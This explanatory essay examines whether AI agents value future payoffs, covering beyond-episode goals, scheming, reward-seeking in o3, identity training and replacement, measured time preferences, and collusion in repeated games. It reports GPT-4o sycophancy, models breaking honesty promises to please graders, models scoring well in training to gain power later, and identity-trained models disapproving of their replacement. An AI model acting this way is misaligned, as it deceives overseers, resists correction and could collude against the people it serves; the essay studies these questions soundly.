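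Such selection has happened in practice, though over days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. Training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, so the release decision probably let through a tendency that training had already strengthened. The case is evidence that developers' choices affect which behaviour survives, but not that those choices favour patience.

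Carlsmith expects selection by researchers and developers to be much weaker than gradient descent. The small amount of information in each choice supports this, since choosing one of eight versions conveys at most three bits about which behavior does well. OpenAI also released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, although each combined many changes it had tested separately. This may change if models learn continuously while in use, because selection would then never stop. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that one would have to specify which moment of deployment a prediction is about.

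### Is short-sightedness the default?

There is a good case that ordinary policy-gradient training does not reward behaviour across the episode boundary. An agent that gives up reward inside the episode for a gain outside it scores lower, so training makes that behaviour less likely. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, plain REINFORCE produced defectors even though the later gain was twice the sacrifice. Common practice also favours short horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that most deployed recommenders optimise only for immediate engagement. It adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's responses supply the reward, is similar when each response counts as a single action.

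But LaMer also uses policy gradients, and its models learned to act for rewards that come after the current attempt ends. The short-sightedness therefore comes from the engineers' choice of which rewards to credit to which actions. Gradient descent also works when rewards are credited over a long span, though learning is harder.

A short episode can also reward long-range behavior if the evaluator looks ahead. Suppose a manager immediately rewards an agent's pricing proposals according to their likely effect on next year's profit. If the manager's predictions were perfect, the gradients would be the same as if training had waited a year for the results. Carlsmith still doesn't count the year as part of the incentivised episode, because the gradients depend on a prediction rather than the outcome. This distinction matters little for cooperation. A manager who marks down price cuts for fear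 of a price war would still train the agent to cooperate, even if each episode lasted only one round.

Short-sightedness concerns what an agent values and need not limit what it can foresee. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a language model predicting the next move in a chess game. To do this well, the model probably has to work out how the opponent will respond several moves later, even if it values only the accuracy of its next prediction.

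Training does not reward effects beyond the episode when rewards depend only on what happened within it, credit stops at its end, and nobody selects among the resulting models based on later results. Even then, training discourages far-sighted behaviour only if it reduces reward within the episode, so it does not discourage a longer-range goal that leaves that reward unchanged.

What an agent learns to do in repeated games therefore depends on whether its training episode is a round or a whole match. Consider a match of 20 rounds against grim trigger, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. If each round is a separate episode, policy-gradient training favours defecting every time, which earns 24 points over the match. If the whole match is one episode and γ = 1, the best policy is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 62.

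## Could a model come to care about what happens after its episode?

A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the period that training rewards. A model can acquire one without being rewarded for it, because training selects for behaviour and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model learns to collect gold coins in a simulated game. Its goal might be "get coins in this episode" or "get coins over all time". If nothing it does in one episode affects the coins available in the next, both goals lead to the same play and the same reward, so training cannot favour the shorter-term goal.

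The coin example comes from Carlsmith, who asks in *Scheming AIs* whether models will acquire such goals. He worries that a model with long-range aims might perform well in training only as a way to gain power later. Cooperation in a repeated game requires only that payoffs in later rounds matter to the model now.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

The main argument in favour is that goals don't usually have time limits. A model that practises on mathematics problems might naturally learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given". Even if it had five minutes for each problem, it might still care at minute six whether someone solves it. Making the model indifferent after the five minutes would take extra work, and Carlsmith doubts that developers know how to do it.

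An episode covers a span of calendar time, but a model may also learn to measure time in other units, such as a limit of 100 clicks. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a limit in clicks keeps a goal within the episode only if the clicks happen to take no longer than the episode does. An agent that learned to look 100 actions ahead in a fast simulation would look almost two years ahead if it later set one price a week.

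One good reply is that many goals have no time limit because they are not about consequences. A model might care that its answer is honest and be indifferent to everything the answer later causes, which Carlsmith counts as a within-episode goal. The other good reply is that training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever it reduces reward now. If the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it scores zero. Even idle planning for the distant future uses effort that could have earned reward.

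How much this penalty matters depends on how often training makes the model choose between the present and the future. Developers can create such choices, for example by offering the coin collector fewer coins now for more later and training it to refuse. This works less well on a model that understands its situation, which might refuse only because it knows it is in training. Without such offers, a model that solves thousands of unconnected problems may almost never face the choice, so the penalty would rarely apply.

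Training might even directly extend a model's goals further into the future. A model with long-range aims could have a reason to score well now, so a change that gave it such aims could raise its reward. But gradient descent moves in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend the evening with his family, so that he becomes devoted to the far future. That seems impossible, but Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because people once had the same intuition about the evolution of eyes.

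Goals might also change as a model thinks about them. Redwood Research suggests that a small long-term goal could displace larger short-term ones, because a model that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire. If this happened in one instance (a single running copy), the change could spread to others through shared memory. But Redwood Research also says that short-term motives may shape what a model comes to want, and Carlsmith points out that reflective people often choose short-term aims.

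### Long episodes and short episodes with long aims

Developers who want an agent to work towards distant results can either train it on long episodes or train it on short ones and reward behaviour that looks good for the long run. The two methods may lead the agent to care about different things.

Month-long episodes still give no reward for anything that happens after the month, but Carlsmith thinks they make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. The model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it would be better prepared to pursue a longer-range goal. He also has a hunch that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future, but admits he can't justify it.

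Long episodes soon become impractical, since a company can't wait a year for the result of each attempt. It can instead use an evaluator, like the manager in the earlier pricing example, who immediately rewards actions for their likely effect on next year's profit. The model might then learn to care about next year's profit, a beyond-episode goal that the company has created on purpose. Or it might learn to care about the evaluator's approval, which it gets within the episode. If the evaluator judges well, both goals produce the same actions. The evaluator also has less information than the year's actual results would provide, and may be unable to tell whether a plan makes money by harming others. Carlsmith therefore thinks this method carries a greater risk of instilling the wrong long-term goal.

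Safety training may already teach models something like concern for what happens after the episode. Carlsmith observes that developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would go off ten years later, although the training episode may be one short conversation. But a model can meet this demand by learning a rule about requests for bombs, without caring what happens in ten years.

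An agent can also help with a long-term plan without caring whether it succeeds. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year and asks an AI for one step at a time. The AI cares only about the user's immediate approval. If the user can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to win approval is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. Advice that serves a long-term plan is therefore poor evidence that the AI giving it has a long-term goal.

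### What current models show

The best recent measurements concern reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its output) will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% if they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

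As training went on, o3 became more responsive to the grader's wishes. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, in which case nothing after the score matters to it, or as a means to something later, which would be a beyond-episode goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish between these two motives. In a follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the same team judges that current models probably seek approval without an ulterior motive. They propose changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals, since only a model with an ulterior motive should respond to that change, but they have no results yet.

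A pure reward-seeker's patience would depend on what it considers its episode to be. Redwood Research notes that such a model might regard its entire deployment as one long episode. It could then cooperate with a trading partner for months without caring about anything after the episode, as long as it expected the final score to reflect the whole relationship.

AI companies have also looked for dangerous long-range goals in their models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported no evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that it pursues across many situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. One reason it gave was that training used no extremely long or real-world tasks that might encourage power-seeking. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model rate nearly all the training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they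 rewarded power-seeking or broad influence over the world, and none scored above 18. The company also found it hard to deliberately produce a model with a coherent hidden goal.

Anthropic's later assessments are similar. In April 2026 it said that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, though the model would sometimes misbehave to complete a difficult task. When newer models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic found that they never stopped trying to solve the exercise. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls undetected severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". The outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), describes itself as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's own report. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking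 AIs* (2026) expresses more concern about current models, but it too describes their misalignment as somewhat incoherent and centred on doing well in training and tests.

This is decent evidence that current models don't pursue grand hidden plans, but much weaker evidence about their patience, because these assessments tested for dangerous goals. A model whose goal was for its client's business to do well next year would pass all of them, and that goal could be enough to sustain cooperation or collusion.

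### What such a goal would do in a repeated game

A model that cares about a distant outcome and doesn't discount it resembles a player with δ close to 1 only if it expects the outcome to depend on how others respond to what it does now. Suppose two purchasing agents deal with the same cement supplier. One wants its firm to earn as much as possible over the next 20 years and will need cement every month. It expects that if it cheats the supplier today, the supplier will retaliate in hundreds of later deals, so it cooperates. The other wants a dam to stand for 100 years and needs only one delivery. It cares about a more distant future than the first agent does, but it cheats because the supplier's retaliation can't hurt the dam.

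Even an agent that cares only about the final result may have reason to prefer early payoffs. If it wants as much money as possible in 20 years and can invest at 2% per round, a dollar next round is worth 1/1.02, or about 98 cents, today. This agent has a discount factor of about 0.98 for money, although it doesn't discount its goal at all. This factor is still far above the 0.5 that cooperation against grim trigger requires.

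### Who collects the later payoff?

A shopkeeper who treats a customer fairly today expects to profit from it personally next year. When an AI agent holds back today, the later benefit may go to the same running instance, to another instance of the same weights (the numbers that training produced), or to a successor model. Whether the agent has a reason to hold back depends on which of these it cares about.

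Suppose a firm's purchasing agent deals with a supplier once a week for ten weeks, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. A new instance handles each week, running on the same weights for the first five weeks and on a successor model for the last five. The supplier plays grim trigger against the firm, whichever instance it is dealing with. The table gives the highest total payoff that each choice can lead to from that week on.

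| Whose points the agent counts | Week 1: defect | Week 1: cooperate | Week 5: defect | Week 5: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This instance only | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All instances of the same weights | 9 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| The same weights and the successor | 14 | 32 | 10 | 20 |

An agent that counts only the points its own instance earns defects at once. One that counts the points of every instance running its weights cooperates for four weeks and defects in the fifth, just before its replacement arrives. If it also counts the successor's points, it keeps cooperating in week 5. It does so even if it expects the successor to defect immediately, because cooperating still brings the total to 12 points instead of 10. An agent that cares about the firm's profit acts the same way as one that counts the successor's points, since the firm profits equally whichever model earns them.

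Partial concern for later instances can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose instead that the game has no fixed end, continues with probability 0.9 after each round, and is played by a new instance in every round. Each instance values later instances' points at a fraction w of its own. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 27w and defecting 5 + 9w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/9. If the game continues with probability 0.6, w has to be above 2/3.

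*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) offers some evidence about what a model might regard as itself. Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues stating what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself, and whether it would approve of being shut down and replaced.

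| What "I" refers to | Says the copy is itself | Approves replacement by an identical copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

When asked how to set up a more capable successor, the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers, compared with 4% for models without the training.

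A few statements about identity can therefore change which future systems a model treats as its own continuation. In the purchasing example, a similar change could move an agent to a different row of the table, so that it cooperates in the first week instead of defecting, even though δ stays the same. But Hao and Ho's scenarios were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and none required a model to give up something now so that a copy could gain later. The models without identity training almost never regarded a copy as themselves, yet they accepted an unrelated replacement more readily than an identical one. If such a model gives weight to payoffs that a later instance will collect, it is more likely to do so out of concern for the user or the task than for itself.

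## How patient do language models look when their time preferences are measured?

Training could lead a language model to give later payoffs a lot of weight or almost none, so researchers have tried to measure that weight. Most have used tests that economists and psychologists designed for people. Language models look several times more patient than people on some of these tests, but on others they appear to give almost no weight to payoffs a week away.

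### Two ways to measure patience

The more common method is to offer a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Suppose someone is indifferent between $50 today and $100 in 30 days. Their daily discount factor δ then satisfies 50 = 100 × δ³⁰, so δ is about 0.977. Psychologists often fit a hyperbolic curve instead, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. On that curve, a sum A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, where k is the discount rate. In this example, k is 1/30, or about 0.033 a day. A more patient person has a higher δ and a lower k.

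The other method infers a discount factor from a sequence of decisions, usually a job search. An unemployed worker receives a benefit b each day and one job offer. Accepting means earning that wage every day from then on, and rejecting means collecting the benefit and seeing a new offer tomorrow. A patient worker holds out for more. The lowest wage the worker will take is the reservation wage, w*, at which accepting and waiting are worth the same:

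w*/(1−d) = b + d × E[max(w, w*)]/(1−d)

Here d is the effective discount factor, w is tomorrow's offer, and E[…] is an average over the possible offers. Rearranging gives

d = (w* − b) / (E[max(w, w*)] − b).

Suppose the benefit is 100 and tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be 100 or 200. A reservation wage of 150 implies d = 50/75, or about 0.67. A reservation wage of 190 implies a d of about 0.95, and one of 110 implies about 0.18.

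### Language models look for a job

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues gave this problem to eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They varied the benefit, the spread of offers and the stated chance that the process would end. For each combination, they showed the model a range of wages, recorded which ones it accepted, and looked for the wage at which it switched from rejecting to accepting.

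The average discount factors fell between about 0.2 and 0.8 per period, where a period is a day in the job-search wording. For nearly every model, estimates under the same wording had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so changing the wages and benefits could easily move a model's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7. Cook and colleagues had expected impatience, because training rewards models for giving users a satisfactory answer straight away.

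Rewording the problem without changing its mathematics moved the estimates even more. One version replaced the job with a financial asset that pays a regular dividend, and the model had to decide whether to sell it. Compared with that version, the job-search wording raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and by 0.24 for Gemma 3, but lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4 and by 0.52 for OLMo 2.

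Often no discount factor fit a model's choices. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight, nearly always had a clear reservation wage, but the regressions cover 1,080 of its reservation wages and only 874 discount factors. For Phi 4 Reasoning, they cover 758 and 324. In many of the failures, the model was willing to work for less than the benefit. That leaves it worse off every day, so no amount of impatience can justify it.

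The models also barely used the stated chance that the process would end. A higher chance should lower the reservation wage. In the example above, adding a 10% chance of ending each day should lower it from 150 to about 143 for a worker with d = 0.67. For seven of the eight models, a one-standard-deviation change in the stated chance moved the reservation wage by less than 2, on a base of roughly 200. A one-standard-deviation change in the average offer moved it by 24 to 48. The eighth model, OLMo 2, instead raised its reservation wage when the chance of ending rose.

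There is another reason to doubt that these numbers measure patience. Every version of the prompt told the model to accumulate as much income, money or score as it could before the process ended. That objective contains no discounting, so δ should be 1 and d should equal the chance of continuing. A low estimate therefore means that the model stopped searching too soon to meet that objective. Impatience would cause this, but so would a simple rule such as "accept anything above the average offer". In the example, this rule gives a reservation wage of 150 and an apparent discount factor of 0.67, whatever the chance of ending. It would also produce reservation wages that change with the average offer but not with the chance of ending, which is roughly the pattern Cook and colleagues found.

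### Money now or money later

Early tests with sums payable on different dates also found impatience. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants and choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait at an interest rate of 200% a year than at 5%. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but its implied discount rate exceeded 100% a year in all 22 languages tested. With US dollars in English it was 119%, or a yearly discount factor of 0.46. The human studies they used for comparison all found rates below 100%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its rate, though in many languages it stayed above 100%.

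Three years later, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from the same kind of question. The researchers used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. A Claude model, a Gemini model and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B all had a discount rate k of 0.0016 a day, and the smaller Qwen3-4B had 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. Even when the Qwen models were told to answer as heroin patients, their rates stayed below 0.005, while real heroin patients score 0.025.

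This patience did not hold when the amounts changed. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum until the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B flipped on 26 of them, and the flip points implied a mean k of 0.076 and a median of 0.018. The model was about five times more patient than people on the standard questions but, judging by the mean, about six times less patient than people with the varied amounts. Reasoning before answering made the problem worse. Qwen3-4B then preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, having cited inflation as a reason to turn down a smaller later sum. In another case, while playing a heroin patient, it gave nearly identical arguments for taking $47 at once whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 in the first case and chose to wait in the second.

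An agent that discounts the future should require more compensation for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested for this pattern with sums of $6 to $85 and delays of up to six months. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show it. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) also found a consistent pattern in a larger model, GPT-4o, whose choices between sums at different delays closely fitted a hyperbolic curve.

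Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment and asked at which one they would first choose the later payment. The reported discount factors run from 0.62 to 0.95, but the list could not measure anything outside that range. The delays were a few weeks, so even 0.62 is equivalent to about 0.98 per day. The models' reactions to instructions are more informative. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became much more patient when told to be future-oriented instead of present-oriented. GPT-4o became less patient, Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and the smallest Llama model's answers were scattered.

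### Newer models and deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models, some of them much more capable, on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline by which the result would count. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model should take it if the goal is to have money by the deadline.

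Claude Opus 4.7 always chose the deliverable sum, and GPT-5.4 did at least 97% of the time. Most of the small open models failed. One version of Qwen3-4B picked the undeliverable sum about half the time because it almost always chose whichever option was listed first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass by following a fixed rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option". But that rule gives the right answer at each of these deadlines, so the test can't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 was reasoning about delivery.

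When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for the two larger sums every time. An agent indifferent between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years has a yearly discount factor of about 0.84. If the later sum is $300,000, the factor is 0.75. GPT-5.4 therefore behaves roughly like an investor with a yearly factor near 0.84, or over 0.999 per day. Both models are among the newest in any of the studies, although their developers have since released stronger ones.

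Other recent models had no real time preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94% of the time when the sooner option came first and 17% when it came second. The order of the options almost entirely explains its average of 55%, which could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting.

### Changing the preference from inside

Researchers can also look for time preference in a model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced it in Qwen3-4B using several methods, which converged on the middle and upper layers. They then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity at one layer as it ran. At the best setting, this made long-term answers about 3.4 times more likely relative to short-term ones.

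In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) did the same with the larger Qwen3-32B. They built the steering pattern from contrasting answers, such as one about what a team can deliver in 30 days and another about where it wants to be in ten years. They then had the model advise a user who could take one sum now or a larger one later, with delays from an hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large on average before the model recommended waiting. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. A random pattern of the same size had smaller, inconsistent effects.

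So something inside these models influences how they trade off the near and far future, and its influence carries over from plans to choices about money. It may not be time preference alone, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and short-term ones more urgent. Leng and Nguyen found in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* that pushing models towards risk-seeking lowered their implied discount rate, while pushing towards caution raised it. A cautious model may prefer money today because money promised for next year might never arrive. Its choice then reflects δ multiplied by the chance of being paid, just as a player's choice in a repeated game reflects δp.

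### How far apart are the results?

The table converts the main findings into the value today of $100 due tomorrow or in 30 days.

| Measurement | Rate | $100 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job search, top of the range of averages | δ = 0.8 a day | $80.00 | $0.12 |
| Kirby questionnaire, upper limit for the models | k = 0.005 a day | $99.50 | $86.96 |
| Kirby questionnaire, people | k = 0.013 a day | $98.72 | $71.94 |
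| Qwen3-4B, mean when the sums were varied | k = 0.076 a day | $92.94 | $30.49 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, choices in dollars | 119% a year | $99.79 | $93.77 |

A discount factor of 0.8 a day and a hyperbolic rate of 0.005 a day cannot describe the same trait. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 a day would take $1 today over $800 in 30 days. The hyperbolic rate would have to be 0.25 a day, 50 times as high as 0.005, to produce the same drop in value over the first day.

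The human benchmarks also differ. Goli and Singh judged GPT-4 impatient in 2023 because they compared it with studies that found low yearly discount rates in people. Over 30 days, its discount rate is lower than that of the people who answered the Kirby questionnaire. Whether a model is "more patient than humans" therefore depends partly on which people it is compared with and how researchers questioned them.

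### Which explanation fits?

Some of the gap could come from differences between models, since Cook and colleagues tested different ones from those that answered the Kirby questionnaire. But that can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-4B's mean rate rose thirtyfold when the sums changed, and rewording alone moved OLMo 2's discount factor by half its possible range.

In some tests, the role a prompt assigns affects how patient a model looks. Goli and Singh's prompt asked the model to act as a survey participant, and the job-search prompt begins by telling the model it is a worker. In Mazyaki and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when playing finance ministers and less patient in a national disaster, and they leaned towards the future when told to answer as an AI. Their answers may therefore reflect the character in the prompt. Qwen3-8B sometimes became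 more patient when playing a heroin patient, because its reasoning focused on recovery and self-control. In the job-search problem, however, invented personal backgrounds made almost no difference.

Another possible explanation is that models recall textbook problems. Cook and colleagues disguised the job-search problem as a market because many models recognised it immediately. The Kirby questions are decades old and probably appear in training data, which would help explain why Qwen3-4B looked sensible on them but erratic once the amounts changed. But recognising the job-search problem can't have made all models more patient, because the undisguised version lowered the estimates for two of them.

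The order of the options distorts choices between two sums, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it can't explain the low figures in the job search, where the model only accepts or rejects a single offer. Those figures are most likely low because small models are bad at working out when to stop searching. If so, the 0.2 to 0.8 range is weak evidence of how much they care about later income, and the questionnaires are somewhat better evidence. The questionnaires suggest that capable models are fairly patient when they choose or give advice about money, though small models' answers contain large errors.

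### Why money answers may not carry over to games

The choice of test can change whether agents are predicted to cooperate. Suppose two agents set prices once a week. With k = 0.005 a day, the next round has a weight of about 0.97, far above the 0.5 that cooperation against grim trigger requires, but with δ = 0.8 a day, the weight is 0.21 and cooperation fails. If the rounds follow each other within seconds, as they do in most experiments with language models, any plausible daily rate gives the next round nearly full weight. A model might instead discount by round, but choices between dated sums of money can't show whether it does.

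Choices about money also reflect both time preference and financial knowledge, because money received early can be invested. A model that accepts a 500% premium for waiting may only be giving good financial advice, and it doesn't receive the money itself. In a game, it may pursue a score, its user's profit or its grader's approval, and it could discount each at a different rate.

Above all, neither instrument includes another player, so neither tests foresight or memory. A model could pass every monetary test of patience and still defect in the first round of a repeated game because it does not predict retaliation.

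## What changes if an agent discounts the near future more steeply than the far future?

An ordinary discount factor gives exponential discounting, in which each round of delay cuts a payoff's value by the same proportion, whether the delay starts now or in a year. People and animals often discount the near future more steeply. Waiting one more day matters a lot to them if they could have the reward now, but hardly at all if the reward is a year away. An agent that discounts this way can plan to cooperate and then defect when the time comes.

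Two formulas describe the pattern. Hyperbolic discounting, the curve from the money questionnaires, gives a payoff t rounds away the weight 1/(1+kt). Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where the extra factor β applies to every payoff that is not immediate. The agent has a present bias if β is below 1 and discounts exponentially if β = 1.

| Delay in rounds | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 |
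|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the preference reversals this causes. Many people would take $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

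A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 a day prefers $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, because tomorrow's payment is worth only about $917,000 to it today. If the smaller payment is a year away and the larger one comes a day later, they are worth about $13,500 and $14,800 to it now, so it plans to wait for the larger one. It switches to the smaller payment once that payment is less than five days away. An exponential agent never switches, because the larger payment is always worth 1.1δ times the smaller one, where δ is the agent's daily discount factor.

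### How much more patience does cooperation need?

Suppose a present-biased player faces grim trigger. Cooperating forever is worth R + βδR/(1−δ), and defecting is worth T + βδP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

βδ(R−P)/(1−δ) ≥ T−R,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R) / ((T−R) + β(R−P)).

The gain from defecting comes now and the punishment comes later, so β reduces only the weight of the punishment. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cooperation holds if δ ≥ 1/(1+β).

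Tit-for-tat is more fragile. A player can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and return to mutual cooperation. The player gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so steady cooperation requires βδ ≥ 2/3.

| β | Lowest δ against grim trigger | Lowest δ against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | No δ is enough |

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, combine β and δ into a single number, βδ/(1−δ+βδ). An endless stream of equal payoffs has the same value under this constant discount factor as it does under β and δ. Comparing it with the usual threshold of 0.5 gives the same condition for grim trigger.

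With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.6, the weight on the next round is only 0.42, but the player still cooperates with grim trigger because cooperating is worth 6.15 points and defecting 6.05. The extra reduction from β applies only once, so later rounds add more value than the next round's weight suggests. An experimenter who measured only the trade-off between this round and the next would underestimate the player's willingness to cooperate.

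If the game continues after each round with probability p, δp replaces δ in these conditions. Even with δ = 1, a player with β = 0.5 then cooperates with grim trigger only if p is at least 2/3.

An AI agent could meet the same condition without any bias about time. In the earlier example where a new instance plays every round, each instance values later instances' points at a fraction w of its own, so its weights on successive rounds are 1, wp, wp² and so on. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = w. Economists often describe a present-biased person as a series of selves with conflicting interests, which could be literally true of an agent that runs as a series of separate instances.

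### Does it help to foresee the bias?

Suppose a player with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 will meet a grim-trigger partner in the next round. Valued from the start of that round without β, cooperating is worth 7.5 points and defecting 6.5. While the round is still in the future, β shrinks both values equally, so the player prefers to cooperate. When the round arrives, β shrinks only the payoffs from later rounds. Cooperating is then worth 5.25 points and defecting 5.75, so the player defects.

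Economists call such a player naive if it expects to keep to its plan, and sophisticated if it foresees that it will abandon the plan. A naive player sincerely promises to cooperate and then defects. A sophisticated player knows it would break that promise, so it would welcome a contract that immediately fined it more than half a point for defecting, because it would then cooperate and never incur the fine.

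Without a contract, an agent may not benefit from foreseeing that its preferences will change. Against tit-for-tat, a naive player with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 defects today and intends to cooperate from tomorrow on. It cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, but then it faces the original temptation and defects again. It alternates between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. A sophisticated player who expects to alternate can't do better by changing its move in any single round, so it may alternate too.

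Chade and colleagues assume sophisticated players, who choose the best current move given what they will actually do later. When a person decides alone, such as whether to save or smoke, today's self may wish that tomorrow's self would act differently. Chade and colleagues prove that players in repeated games can avoid this conflict. Sophisticated players can sustain the same courses of play using only strategies under which no player wants its later self to deviate. Under these strategies, the other players threaten every deviation with the worst available punishment. A deviation is most tempting in the round when it happens, so a threat that deters it then also deters planning it in advance.

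### Weaker threats

Raising β or δ never makes cooperation harder to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma, but Chade and colleagues show that this is not true of every game. In one of their examples, δ is 0.7 and one player punishes the other by making them accept an immediate loss. When β rises from 0.52 to 0.57, the punished player's lowest equilibrium payoff rises from 0.100 to 0.104. That player can always refuse the loss and face the worst future the other player can impose. A less biased player gives that future more weight, and since it still has some value, the threat is slightly weaker.

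In *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, Obara and Park (2015) studied games in which all players act alike, such as one where firms each choose how much to produce. The best collusive arrangement is to do the same thing in every round, whatever the discount curve, but the harshest credible punishment depends on the curve.

In the standard theory, colluding firms can deter cheating with a "stick and carrot" strategy, in which a short price war that loses everyone money is followed by a return to full collusion. The return gives the firms a reason to go through with the war. A present-biased firm in the middle of the war gives extra weight to its current losses, so it needs a milder war or a better reward. But for a firm deciding whether to cheat, both the war and the reward are in the future, and a better reward weakens the deterrent.

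Obara and Park show that if β stays fixed below 1, the harshest punishment of this kind leaves a firm with more than the minimum payoff its rivals could hold it to in a single round, even as δ approaches 1. Chade and colleagues note that a folk theorem still holds in their setting, where β also approaches 1.

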